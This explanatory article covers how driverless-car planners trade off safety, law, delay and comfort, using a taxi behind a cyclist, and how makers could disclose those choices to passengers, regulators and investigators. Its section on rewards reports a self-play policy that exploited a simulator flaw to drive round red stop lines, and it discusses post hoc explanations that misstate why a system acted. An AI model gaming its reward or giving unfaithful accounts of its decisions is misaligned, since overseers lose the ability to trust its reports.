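# Explaining an Autonomous Vehicle's Trade-offs to Passengers and Regulators

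## What does a driverless car trade off, and who wants to know?

A driverless car does all the driving within stated limits, such as a mapped area or a range of weather, and nobody on board has to watch the road. The hardware and software that do the driving are known in regulations as the automated driving system (ADS). Its planner repeatedly compares the manoeuvres open to the car and picks one. Often the choice is easy because one manoeuvre is legal and also the safest and quickest. When every available manoeuvre is worse than another on at least one thing that matters, the planner has to make a trade-off decision. The passenger may want to know what the planner chose and why, and so may people outside the car, the authority that allowed it onto the road and, if something goes wrong, a court.

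Suppose a driverless taxi comes up behind a cyclist riding at 15 km/h. The road has one lane each way, divided by a solid line that the taxi may not cross. The taxi can follow the cyclist for 400 m until the solid line ends, pass within its own lane and leave 0.8 m between them, or cross the line and leave 1.5 m.

Following the cyclist is legal and avoids both a close pass and the oncoming lane, but it delays the passenger and any drivers behind, and the cyclist has a car at their back the whole way. Squeezing past avoids the delay without crossing the line, but the cyclist bears nearly all of the risk, since one wobble could end in a collision. Some countries also set a minimum passing distance, and 0.8 m may well be too close. Crossing the line avoids the delay and gives the cyclist room, but it breaks the rule against crossing and brings some risk of meeting an oncoming car.

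None of the three options beats another outright on risk to the cyclist, delay and respect for the line. Engineers call such options Pareto-optimal, meaning that none can be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another. The planner therefore needs another way to choose. It may use a cost function, which scores each manoeuvre by adding up penalties for things like risk, delay and discomfort, with weights that set how much one unit of each penalty counts against the others. Or it may use a priority order, which ranks rules or values so that a lower one counts only when the higher ones do not settle the choice.

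### Routine driving and the trolley problem

For years, much of the public debate about the ethics of driverless cars focused on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone must choose who dies. In the car version, a crash is unavoidable and the software picks the victim. Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that this focus is too narrow, because driverless cars also distribute risk between road users in regular traffic, whether or not anyone designed them to. A simple rule such as "hit the brakes" does not avoid the problem. For a car behind the cyclist, braking means choosing to follow, which has its own drawbacks. Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher then at Stanford University, made a similar case to general readers. He argued that mundane situations raise the hard questions, that extreme ones are a distraction, and that a city has to agree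 on the answers because they affect everyone in it.

In reply, Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, so even one trolley case per 12 billion miles would mean about 1,000 a year. That rate is only an illustration. The piece also defines a trolley case loosely, as an ethically relevant choice between actions that all foreseeably lead to harm. If "harm" includes a higher risk of harm, the taxi behind the cyclist is close to being a trolley case, and the disagreement is partly about what counts as one.

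Routine cases are more useful to disclose than rare crashes because they recur. A human driver who passes too close to a cyclist makes one mistake, but a weight set slightly too low in a driverless car's software causes that mistake across the whole fleet every day. A maker may truthfully say it has no specific rule for a crash that happens once in billions of miles, but it does have a policy on slow cyclists, because its cars have to respond in some way each time they meet one.

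### What eighteen experts made of the cyclist

For *Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios*, a study from Delft University of Technology, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles, twelve from universities and six from industry. The researchers began with open questions about what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and sorted the reasons in the answers into thirteen categories.

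Safety, rule compliance, efficiency and comfort are the four categories that conflict when the car is behind the cyclist. Fairness, environmental impact and acceptance (whether people come to trust and use the technology) concern more than a single trip. Social appropriateness, cultural adaptation and interaction management concern how the car fits in with the people around it. One expert pointed out that a Dutch cyclist usually rides on unless a pedestrian clearly commits to crossing, and that the same conduct could look improper in California. The remaining three categories are continuous control, control transition and vigilance. The last two concern handing control to a human, so they mostly don't apply to a driverless taxi.

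The team also sorted the reasons into four levels by how closely they relate to the car's movements. Normative reasons come from law, morals and social expectations, strategic ones from the goals of the trip, tactical ones from interactions with other traffic, and operational ones from moment-to-moment control. A category can belong to several levels. Rule compliance, for example, is normative because it respects the law and tactical because it makes the car's driving predictable to others.

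The experts then watched a video of a car behind a cyclist. The preprint that Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title gives the accompanying description: the passenger has an important meeting, the road has solid double yellow lines, the cyclist is moving at half the car's speed, no safe passing zone is in sight and the opposite lane is empty. Experts who predicted that the car would follow the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Only one, the sole participant who specialised in the legal side of automated vehicles, said that it *should* follow. Several others said that it should overtake, even across the line, and mentioned frustrated drivers behind, extra emissions and the stress on a cyclist with a car close behind. Participants cited safety both as a reason to avoid a risky manoeuvre and as a reason to keep traffic moving steadily. An expert from the United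 Kingdom noted that drivers there may overtake a cyclist who is travelling below 10 mph, so crossing the line to pass the taxi's cyclist, at 15 km/h (about 9.3 mph), could be lawful in one country and an offence in another.

Suryana and colleagues asked 18 experts to rank what the cyclist, the road policymaker and the passenger wanted. Of the 17 who answered, 12 put the cyclist first and five put the policymaker first. Nobody put the passenger first, and ten put the passenger last. The other expert declined to rank them because legal and safety obligations, not preferences, should decide the matter. The researchers derive a three-part principle from these responses. The safety of the most vulnerable road users comes first. The car should obey the law by default, but it can depart from the rules when strict obedience would work against those users or wider public interests, provided that safety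 is fully maintained. Any departure must serve the public good, not just the occupants' convenience.

The principle rules out the squeeze and probably allows the taxi to cross the line when the other lane is clear, but only for the sake of the cyclist or the traffic behind, not for the passenger's meeting. A bystander could not tell whether the taxi crossed for an acceptable reason, because the movement could be exactly the same either way.

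The study is good evidence that informed people do not treat a solid line as absolute, but much weaker evidence about what the public would accept, since nobody was interviewed as a cyclist or a passenger, and all but one of the experts worked in the Netherlands, the United States or the United Kingdom. The interviewers did not ask outright what the car should do in the video, so the "should" answers come only from experts who volunteered them. Five experts expected a human driver to take over and overtake, which a passenger in a driverless taxi cannot do. The ranking task set a passenger who wanted to be punctual against a cyclist who wanted a safe gap, which probably favoured the cyclist. The four levels are also less reliable than the list of categories. Before the coders discussed their differences, their agreement on what counted as strategic or operational was low, with kappa (a measure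 on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement) at 0.22 or below.

An interview study also cannot establish how many seconds of delay would justify a given increase in risk, because it yields only an order of importance. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) partly fills this gap with formulas that score from 0 to 1 how well the car's behaviour satisfies each party's reasons. Following a cyclist for a long time counts against both the driver's wish to arrive quickly and the cyclist's comfort. Somebody still has to choose the thresholds and constants in those formulas, because the experts' ranking does not determine them.

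### Description, explanation and justification

A person who asks the taxi's maker "why did it do that?" may want a description, an explanation or a justification. A description is an account of what the car did, for example that it crossed the solid line, passed the cyclist at 1.5 m and returned to its lane. An explanation gives the cause, for instance that the sensors showed an empty lane ahead and the planner's penalty for crossing the line was smaller than its penalty for more delay. A justification is a reason to think the action was acceptable, perhaps that the cyclist got a safe gap and nobody was endangered.

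People easily confuse these, and presenting a justification as an explanation does the most damage. "It crossed the line to give the cyclist room" sounds like an explanation, but if the penalty on delay decided the planner's choice, it is only a justification, however reasonable. An explanation is faithful when it reports the factors that produced the decision. Post hoc explanations run the greatest risk of being unfaithful because a separate process produces them after the decision, and nothing forces them to agree with the process that made it. Conversely, "It passed at 0.8 m because the weight on delay was high" might be faithful and useful to an investigator, but it would not justify the decision.

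Suryana and colleagues define the reasons in their thirteen categories as considerations that justify an action, as opposed to those that motivate it. Their list is therefore a good vocabulary for arguing about whether the taxi behaved well, but it cannot show why any particular planner chose an action.

Many questions also imply a comparison. A passenger who asks why the taxi is still behind the cyclist means "why are we waiting rather than overtaking?" This calls for a contrastive explanation, which gives the reason the car chose one option over a named alternative. A regulator considering the same situation may be comparing waiting with squeezing past the cyclist, and so need a different answer.

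### The audiences

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on terminology, calls the person who receives an explanation its addressee, and sorts addressees with similar needs into target groups. A driverless car has at least six target groups with different needs.

Passengers mostly want to know what is going on and whether it is all right. In a car that may hand control back to a human, they need to know this for safety. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review of the field, observes that once the vehicle can handle every situation itself, transparency may serve trust and comfort more than safety. A prototype taxi system in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows how little explanation a passenger may need. A language model compares the passenger's latest request with the car's current action and the surrounding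 traffic, and calls for an explanation only if the action clearly conflicts with the request, or delays it, for a safety reason. If the passenger has asked to go faster and the taxi stays behind a cyclist, it explains why. If it crosses a solid line to pass the cyclist, it would probably say nothing, because it is doing what the passenger asked. That may suit the passenger, but an authority would ask about that manoeuvre first.

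Other road users have no screen to read. The cyclist needs to predict what the taxi will do in the moment and, as a member of the public, has an interest in how the whole fleet treats cyclists. Approval authorities care more about the policy than about any single event. They want evidence for it from verification (checking by proof, test or simulation that a system meets its written specification) and often from a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Accident investigators need as much detail about one event as the car recorded. Courts draw on the investigators' findings and on evidence of how carefully the company worked. Developers want the most detail, down to the penalty that decided the car's choice, because they have to change it.

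IEEE 7001-2021 is a published standard for grading how much transparency such groups should get. IEEE, the engineering association, approved it in December 2021 and published it the following March. It covers autonomous systems of every kind, from chatbots to cars, and its stated principle is that it should always be possible to understand why and how a system behaved as it did (IEEE, 2022). Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), who helped to write the standard, describe the draft in *IEEE P7001*. The draft gives each of five groups (users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses) a scale from 0, no transparency, to 5. Developers are not among the five because the standard treats them as suppliers of the information.

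For users, level 1 in the draft is a manual that explains how the machine will behave in different circumstances. Level 3 is a "why did you just do that?" function that answers in displayed or spoken text, and level 4 answers "what would you do if …?". For certifiers, level 2 calls for descriptions of the system and of how its maker validated it, and level 3 adds "a high level model (simulation)". An authority could use such a model to simulate the taxi coming up behind a thousand cyclists and count how often it crosses the line, which no single answer to a passenger would reveal. The levels for bystanders, as Winfield and colleagues summarise them, cover recognising the machine as a machine and knowing what data it records, but not how it weighs a bystander's safety against someone else's delay.

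The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of a decision and meaningful to the person receiving it. In the terms used above, this definition requires a faithful explanation, not just a justification. But a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a taxi with only a decent manual would pass. Winfield and colleagues themselves warn that a bare statement of compliance would mislead. They hoped that versions for particular fields, including vehicles, would follow. IEEE lists no active projects for the working group.

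They also wrote in 2021 that the "why" and "what if" functions went beyond the state of the art in robotics. Progress since then looks uneven. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a review that uses its own six-level scale, assigns level 2 to systems that notice when their behaviour needs explaining and then explain it unprompted. Above level 2, the review found only conceptual work, some of it with partial prototypes.

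The investigators' scale comes closest to the trade-off itself. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* criticizes the simple event recorders in driverless cars for showing what went wrong but not why. Level 3 of the draft would have the car log its high-level decisions, such as "overtake", and level 4 would have it log the reasons for them. An investigator would need a level 4 log to learn whether the taxi crossed the line for the cyclist's sake or the passenger's. Winfield and colleagues note that such a log needs access to the control system's internal processes, which a robot's software interface does not normally expose.

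## Where is the trade-off settled?

Engineers settle most of the trade-off before the taxi leaves the depot. On the road, the planner compares manoeuvres many times a minute, using either weights, rankings and limits that people chose months earlier or a driving policy trained with data and rewards that people chose. To learn why the taxi crossed the solid line, an investigator needs to know what the car perceived and which settings it applied. Its perceptions differ with every cyclist, but the settings normally stay the same until the next software update.

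### Weights in a cost function

Suppose the taxi would drive at 45 km/h without the cyclist. Following the cyclist for 400 m at 15 km/h then takes 96 s instead of 32 s, a delay of 64 s. Squeezing past adds no delay, and crossing the line adds 4 s. Assume that the risk is 1 unit for following, 20 for squeezing past and 3 for crossing, and that only crossing breaks a rule. These numbers are invented, as are the weights of 1 point per second of delay, 5 per unit of risk and 20 per line crossing.

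| Manoeuvre | Delay | Risk | Line crossing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 64 × 1 = 64 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 0 | 69 |
| Squeeze past | 0 | 20 × 5 = 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Cross the line | 4 × 1 = 4 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 20 | 39 |

The taxi takes the option with the lowest total, so it crosses. If the maker raises the crossing penalty above 50, following has the lower total and the taxi stays behind the cyclist.

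The weights work as exchange rates. Here one line crossing counts as much as 20 seconds of delay or 4 units of risk. Only the ratios matter, since multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change the vehicle's choice. If a maker announces that safety has "a weight of 5", that number is uninformative without the other weights and the units.

The choice also changes in jumps. With the other weights fixed, the taxi crosses for any risk weight between about 1.4 and 20, squeezes past below that range, and follows above it. A bystander who sees the taxi cross and knows all the other numbers can infer only that the line penalty is below 50.

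*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) simulates almost the same case. A cyclist rides at 5 km/h beside an empty oncoming lane, and the car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap or stay behind. As in the team's supervision framework, each path gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well it suits each party. The parties here are a policymaker (who wants the car in its lane), the driver and the cyclist. With equal weights, the small-gap overtake scored highest and staying behind scored lowest.

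That is hard to reconcile with the Delft interviews, in which most experts put the cyclist first. The constants in the scoring formulas are probably the cause. With the published values, passing a metre closer than the cyclist's threshold lowers the cyclist's safety score by only about 18%, while ten seconds of following beyond the cyclist's tolerance lowers the comfort score by about 86%. A maker could truthfully say that its software gives the cyclist, the passenger and the law equal weight, even if its cars passed very close to cyclists. So a useful disclosure has to include the formulas as well as the weights.

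Suryana and colleagues also propose working backwards from a chosen path to the weights that could have produced it. They suggest that an approval authority could check a car this way without seeing its source code. One manoeuvre gives only a wide range of possible weights, as the taxi's crossing shows. An authority would need many test scenes, chosen close to the points where the car's decision changes, to narrow that range.

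### A ranking instead of a sum

A priority order treats the same three options differently. Suppose the maker's order is to keep risk at or below 5 units, then obey the law, then save time. Squeezing past exceeds the risk limit. Following and crossing both stay within it, but crossing breaks the law, so the taxi follows. Delay doesn't affect this choice, so the taxi would follow for 640 seconds just as it would for 64. Under the weighted sum, a long enough delay always justifies crossing.

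The limit on risk affects the taxi's choice as much as the order of the ranking does, so a ranking is harder to disclose than its one-sentence form suggests. If the maker sets the limit at 20 units instead of 5, squeezing past the cyclist is acceptable. It is also legal in this example and faster than following, so the taxi squeezes past even though the order is still "safety, law, time". If the maker removes the limit and tells the planner to minimise risk, the planner chooses following on safety alone, without checking the law. A company that published its ranking without the limit would leave out what determines whether the taxi passes the cyclist at 0.8 m.

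### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a more flexible kind of ranking that they used on the cars of nuTonomy, a driverless-car developer. A rule *r* gives every possible outcome *x* a number *r*(*x*), which is 0 if the outcome complies and rises with the severity of the violation. A speed rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, so that a car which has to break it does so briefly. A rulebook is a set of such rules with a partial order of priority, which means that some pairs of rules may have no ranking between them. (Strictly it is a pre-order, because two rules may also tie.)

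Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if the following holds:

for every rule *r* with *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), there is a higher-ranked rule *r′* with *r′*(*x*) < *r′*(*y*).

In words, wherever *x* does worse than *y* on a rule, it must do better on a more important one. If all the rules are ranked in a single order, with no ties, this becomes the priority order from the previous example.

The gaps matter most for disclosure. Suppose the taxi's rulebook ranks the limit of 5 risk units above both the law and delay, but doesn't rank those two against each other. Following and crossing both beat squeezing past because they do better on the risk limit. Following does better than crossing on the law but worse on delay, and no higher rule separates them. The rulebook therefore forbids squeezing past but doesn't determine whether the taxi follows or crosses.

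Censi and colleagues allow such gaps deliberately, so that an authority could publish a short rulebook of essentials and let each maker complete it. They prove that a maker can rank two unranked rules, merge tied rules into one or add a new rule below all the others without reversing any strict preference set by the original rulebook. But in the taxi's case, the maker would be settling the choice that people disagree about, so anyone relying on the public rulebook would also need to see the maker's private additions.

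Small changes in ranking had large effects in the company's own tests. When its research car, a Renault Zoe, had to get round a stationary vehicle, it crossed the lane boundary if the planner ranked clearance above lane keeping, and stayed in its lane and passed close if lane keeping ranked higher. In another test, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, too close for the car to stop. When the planner treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. The second ranking leads to a harder impact in order to keep the car from being at fault, which both the passenger and the people in the other vehicle might want to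 know.

Censi and colleagues reported that their production software had about 15 rules, and estimated that covering all the road rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups. They put human safety at the top but considered the order of the other groups open for discussion. They wanted the priorities that concern safety and liability to be set through public regulation rather than by engineers.

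A maker with a rulebook can disclose the rules, the formula for each violation and the ranking in readable form. It would also have to disclose any weights, because engineers reintroduce them when they merge tied rules. In one of the team's lane-change tests, a single constant inside a merged rule changed the car's path. Even with the complete rulebook, a reader could not tell how often each priority decides a real manoeuvre, because that depends on the traffic the car meets. Someone would also have to verify that the software follows the rulebook.

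### Who bears the risk

The taxi's 3 units of risk for crossing could fall mostly on the cyclist, on the passenger or on someone in an oncoming car, and a single total doesn't show which. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) therefore calculate a separate risk for each road user. They multiply the probability of a collision by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. Harm depends on factors such as mass, speed, the angle of impact and whether the person is inside a vehicle, with coefficients fitted to American crash data. They deliberately leave age and gender out of the model.

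Their planner generates many possible paths and calculates every road user's risk on each. It then sorts the paths into levels of validity, in order of priority, and considers a path above a "maximum acceptable risk" only if nothing better exists. In the paper's illustration, overtaking a group of cyclists exceeds the limit, so the car stays behind them. Among the paths at the best available level, the planner picks the one with the lowest cost. The cost of a valid path is a weighted sum of terms for risk, comfort and mobility, but when no valid path is left, only risk counts. The planner repeats this process at each time step.

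The risk term combines four principles:

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

J_B is the average risk across all road users. J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of them, so it penalises unequal shares. J_M depends on the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. J_R gives less weight to risk borne by the people responsible for creating it. For example, two manoeuvres might each carry 6 units of risk in total (the numbers are again invented). The first puts 3 on the passenger and 3 on the cyclist, and the second puts all 6 on the cyclist. J_B is 3 for both, but J_E is 0 for the first and 6 for the second, so the weight w_E determines how strongly the planner avoids putting all the risk on the cyclist.

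Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios with equal weights on the principles and compared it with a "selfish" version that minimised only the car's own risk. The highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists were clearly lower than under the selfish planner, while the highest risks to the car were similar. However, the harm to third parties in the simulated accidents was similar for both planners. The result supports the general idea better than the full formula, because the other vehicles did not react to the car and the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test.

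The team published its code, but no one can tell from it how a particular car would treat a cyclist. The researchers leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to a future social consensus, and a manufacturer would have to choose these values. It would also have to choose the size of the responsibility discount, which the paper does not specify. Under this discount, the planner may give less weight to a cyclist's risk if a collision could happen only where the cyclist had no legal right to be.

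### How long the car takes to be sure

All these risk figures depend on what the car perceives, and perception involves a trade-off between speed and accuracy. The law article *Fast or Accurate?* (Cooper and Levy, 2022) describes a driverless car as a network of sensors that may disagree. One camera may detect a pedestrian whom another cannot see yet, and the car keeps moving while it reconciles the two views. At 45 km/h, the taxi travels about 6 m in every half-second it spends checking that the oncoming lane is empty.

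No single balance between deciding quickly and deciding accurately suits every road. Cooper and Levy suggest that a car that detects a possible pedestrian in the distance on an empty country road may do best to take longer and be sure. On a busy city street, taking an extra half-second to check could be fatal to someone who has just stepped out. They therefore compare the trade-off to "a movable dial dependent on context".

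Cooper and Levy argue that the trade-off between speed and certainty, which engineers can easily treat as a technical detail, involves a choice between values such as safety and efficiency, and that a company which makes this choice deep in its software removes it from public debate. Regulators already weigh speed against certainty elsewhere. The US Food and Drug Administration makes drug companies wait for trial results, whereas the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, lets carmakers certify their own vehicles and relies on recalls if something goes wrong. Cooper and Levy want policymakers to have tools for inspecting how a car makes the trade-off. Before approval, the tools would help policymakers set standards for what a car must do while its sensors disagree. After a crash, they would help policymakers distinguish a reasonable compromise from a bug that the maker blames on the compromise.

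The argument that the setting matters is convincing, but Cooper and Levy are still asking computer scientists to build the tools. They point out that speed and accuracy do not correspond neatly to efficiency and safety, because a slow answer can be dangerous. They also note that detailed logging uses computing power the car needs for driving, so keeping a record involves a similar trade-off.

A maker could still disclose how long its software may wait for the sensors to agree, whether the car slows down in the meantime, and how both vary by road type. None of this would appear in a list of planner weights. The taxi's 3 units of risk for crossing may be low because the lane was empty or because the software stopped checking early.

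### Rewards and training data

In a learned policy, a neural network turns what the car perceives into steering and acceleration, and there may be no number that represents the penalty for crossing a line. The nearest equivalent is the reward function, which scores the policy's behaviour during training.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, show how to extract an exchange rate from a reward function. They compare leaving the car parked with a gamble between arriving and crashing, and find the odds at which the two options score the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that arriving scores 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −90. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten then averages zero, the same as staying parked, and any policy that crashes less often scores higher than not driving.

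Nine published reward functions contained enough detail for this test. Seven gave a higher score to driving halfway and crashing than to leaving the car parked. None of the nine required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. These were research projects, and one was for a racing game, so the figures are not evidence about the taxis on the road today. All eight teams that described how they designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. A company that works this way can publish its weights, but it cannot explain the judgement about risk behind them, because nobody made such a judgement. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that developers paid too little attention to reward design, and noted that the same limitations affect the cost functions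 of conventional planners.

Even a carefully chosen reward does not determine how a car will behave. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies by self-play, in which simulated cars learn by driving among copies of themselves. They used a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they eventually hope to deploy a policy. At the strictest setting, the penalty for crossing a red light equalled the reward for reaching four waypoints. Anyone can work out that trade-off from the reward function, but not how the policy responded to it. The simulator drew each red stop line across only the lane entering the junction, and the policy sometimes drove round the line through the oncoming lane. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 traffic-light violations the researchers inspected.

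The policy followed rules erratically when the reward contained nothing about them. It had no reward for giving way to pedestrians, yet it stopped for someone waiting at a crosswalk in 39% of the test scenes. When Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines at junctions from the policy, its yielding changed in only one of 63 scenes. Someone reading the reward function could have seen that these terms were missing, but could not have predicted the percentages.

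Training data can settle a trade-off without any explicit number. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a policy trained by imitation that failed to respond properly when the car ahead slowed to a stop, because its training data contained too few of the rare moments before a stop. The amount of data also matters, and its effect is hard to predict. In one simulated test in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 100 maps had an at-fault collision rate of 28.9% without human examples, 16.8% with 30 minutes of human driving and 21.8% with three hours. Another method, *SPACeR* (2025), rewards a policy for resembling a model of human drivers. A car trained that way would presumably leave cyclists about as much room as the drivers in the data did, even if that was too little.

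Some experimental systems put the priorities into words instead. *CARE Drive* (2026) writes them into the instructions of a model that processes images and text, and tests whether they change the model's decision about overtaking a cyclist.

The maker of any learned policy can disclose the reward terms, where the data came from and how it selected the examples. But someone who wants to know what the taxi will do behind a cyclist would learn more from the results of simulated encounters.

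### Driving styles and changing contexts

Sisask and colleagues gave their policy the reward weights as inputs, so one network could drive cautiously or recklessly depending on their values. Simulated cars with a collision penalty in the lowest tenth of the range were involved in 49% of all collisions. But raising the penalty for leaving the road beyond a quarter of its maximum made no further difference. *Pictura* (2026), a driving simulator, also supplies each simulated car with its reward weights. A manufacturer could connect such inputs to a button marked "relaxed" or "brisk".

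In the taxi example, a relaxed mode that cut the weight on delay from 1 to 0.4 would make the car follow the cyclist, while a brisk mode that raised the weight to 17 would make the car squeeze past. The button would set the cyclist's risk, though the passenger would think of it as a comfort setting. Geisslinger and colleagues favour some user choice but observe that the maximum acceptable risk concerns all road users. A maker that offers driving styles should therefore disclose which weights each style changes and which limits passengers cannot change.

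*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure that allows both kinds of setting. It builds on a formal model of conflict from *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019), in which each road user has goals, possible actions and beliefs about the world. A winning strategy is one that achieves the user's goals in every situation compatible with those beliefs. Two road users are in conflict when each could achieve its goals with the other's help, but they cannot both achieve all their goals.

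The model resolves conflicts in up to four steps. The vehicles share what they have observed, then their intended strategies, then their goals. If that is not enough, they agree on which goals to give up. This last step needs a function that assigns a value to every combination of goals. In one example, car A wants to move out around an obstacle while car B approaches fast in the next lane. In the most valuable combination they can achieve, neither car crashes and B keeps its speed, so A waits. Damm and colleagues say that the function must reflect morals and law, but they leave it to others to set the values. This function is the item to ask for because it plays the same role as the weights in a cost function.

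The model also distinguishes real conflicts from those the car registers. In an example from Rakow and colleagues, a car that cannot detect a cyclist's discomfort passes too close and registers no conflict. Developers could add better sensing, disable close overtakes or relax the goal of saving time. Until they do, neither the car's log nor any explanation derived from it can include the trade-off, because the software does not represent the cyclist's discomfort.

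Rakow and colleagues define "value-aligned operational design domains" to set a car's priorities by context. An ordinary operational design domain is the stated limits within which a car drives itself. The value-aligned version adds a full or partial hierarchy of goals that the car may sacrifice without asking. It also specifies the conditions for entering, staying in and leaving the domain, and who takes over when the car leaves.

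In their motorway example, the car may trade off emissions, travel time and smooth traffic flow by itself. It may enter the domain only if it does not plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds. The driver has accepted up to 20% more travel time. If the car predicts with 85% confidence that the trip will exceed that limit, it asks the driver what to do. If it predicts with 70% confidence that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

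Disclosing these numbers would be a brief and unusually informative way to explain the limits of the car's discretion. They are less informative about how the car decides within those limits. The three motorway goals start out unranked, and the car resolves conflicts between them by "situational judgement". Rakow and colleagues also don't specify how often a car may set a value aside and still count as upholding it. Their paper proposes a design but doesn't include a working system, so it offers no evidence on how well the handovers would work.

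A driverless taxi has no driver to ask, but the proposal also allows a handover to a remote operator or to another domain with different priorities. It requires a fallback manoeuvre in case no answer arrives in time. When the taxi is behind the cyclist, the obvious fallback is to keep following, so if the operator doesn't reply in time, the engineer who chose the fallback has already made the decision.

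## How can a planner report the trade-off it made?

Before the taxi crosses the solid line, its planner compares scores of 39 points for crossing, 69 for following and 100 for squeezing past. A passenger could do little with these totals, because a point has no meaning outside the maker's software. Researchers have proposed several ways to turn such scores into a comparison that people can check against their own priorities. The methods differ in what they report and in how much of the planner someone must be able to inspect, re-run or retrain.

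### Contrasting the plan with an alternative

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) presents the planner's choice next to an alternative that does better on one quality and worse on another. The test case is a robot that drives through a building and has to arrive quickly, avoid bumping into obstacles and keep out of private areas. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action has a penalty and leads to new situations with known probabilities. A policy is a complete plan for such a model and assigns an action to every situation.

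The designers first have to specify how to measure each quality and how to put it into words. Collisions are events, so the robot's explanation gives the expected number. It gives travel time in a standard unit. A total of "seven points of intrusiveness" would be meaningless because intrusiveness has no standard unit, so the explanation gives the number of places where the robot would be somewhat or very intrusive. The taxi's "3 units of risk" have the same problem, and a maker that used this method would have to translate them into something like the chance of a collision.

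Like the taxi's planner, the robot's picks the policy with the lowest weighted total. To find an alternative worth mentioning, the software then solves a second problem for each quality *i*:

minimise k′_i·C_i(π) + the sum of k_j·C_j(π) over all the other qualities *j*

subject to J_i(π) ≤ J_i(π\*) − δ_i

Here π\* is the policy the planner chose and π is a candidate alternative. J_i is the expected total of quality *i*, where lower is better, and C_i is the same quantity on a common scale. The constraint requires the alternative to improve quality *i* by at least δ_i. Since the constraint already guarantees that improvement, the weight k′_i can be small. The other weights k_j stay the same, so the search finds the alternative that achieves the improvement with the least harm to the other qualities, as the planner weighs them.

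The taxi chose to cross the line, with 4 s of delay, 3 units of risk and one line crossing. If δ for risk is 1 unit, the alternative may carry at most 2 units of risk, and only following, at 1 unit, qualifies. A search for fewer line crossings also gives following, because squeezing past avoids the line too but is worse overall. A search for less delay gives squeezing past.

A sentence template turns each result into text. For the first alternative, it would produce something like this: "I could reduce the risk by 2 units and break no rule by following the cyclist instead. However, this would take 60 s longer. I decided not to do that because the lower risk and the unbroken rule are not worth the extra time." If a quality doesn't conflict with any other, the explanation gives its value as the best possible.

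The passenger learns something about the weights without seeing them. For this planner, 2 units of risk and a line crossing together count for less than 60 s of delay. The comparison with squeezing past shows that 17 units of risk count for more than 4 s and a line crossing. A passenger who disagrees can object to either of these specific trade-offs.

The size of δ affects what the passenger hears. If δ is very small, the alternative may be almost identical to the plan. In the taxi's case, no option qualifies if δ is 3 units, and poorly designed software might then report that the risk was already as low as possible. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore suggest a soft constraint, which penalises an alternative for missing the target but doesn't exclude it. They leave the size of the target and the penalty to the designer, and add that a user's question could set the target.

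*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a method that lets the user choose the alternative to compare with the plan. The method turns a question such as "why cross rather than follow?" into an extra constraint, and the same planner solves the problem again with that constraint. The user can then ask about the new plan. The method works with any planner that accepts such constraints, but it cannot directly answer questions about how the planner searches.

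Explanations of this kind are faithful in one important respect, because the planner uses the same weights to choose the plan and to rank the alternative below it. The first-person wording is less reliable, because "I decided not to do that" suggests that the planner considered following and rejected it, but the software may have generated the alternative only after choosing the plan. "Not worth the extra time" also explains the choice without justifying it.

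### Whether the contrast helps people judge a plan

Sukkerd and colleagues tested the explanations on 106 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded seven who gave invalid answers. Each of the other 99 received a list of prices, such as a dollar per second of travel time, and had to treat them as their own priorities. They then saw three proposed routes on building maps and said whether each was the best available at those prices and how confident they were.

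For half of the questions, the robot had planned with the participant's prices, so its route was the best. For the other half, it had planned with different priorities. All participants saw the route and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty participants, chosen at random, also saw one to three alternatives with the contrastive sentences.

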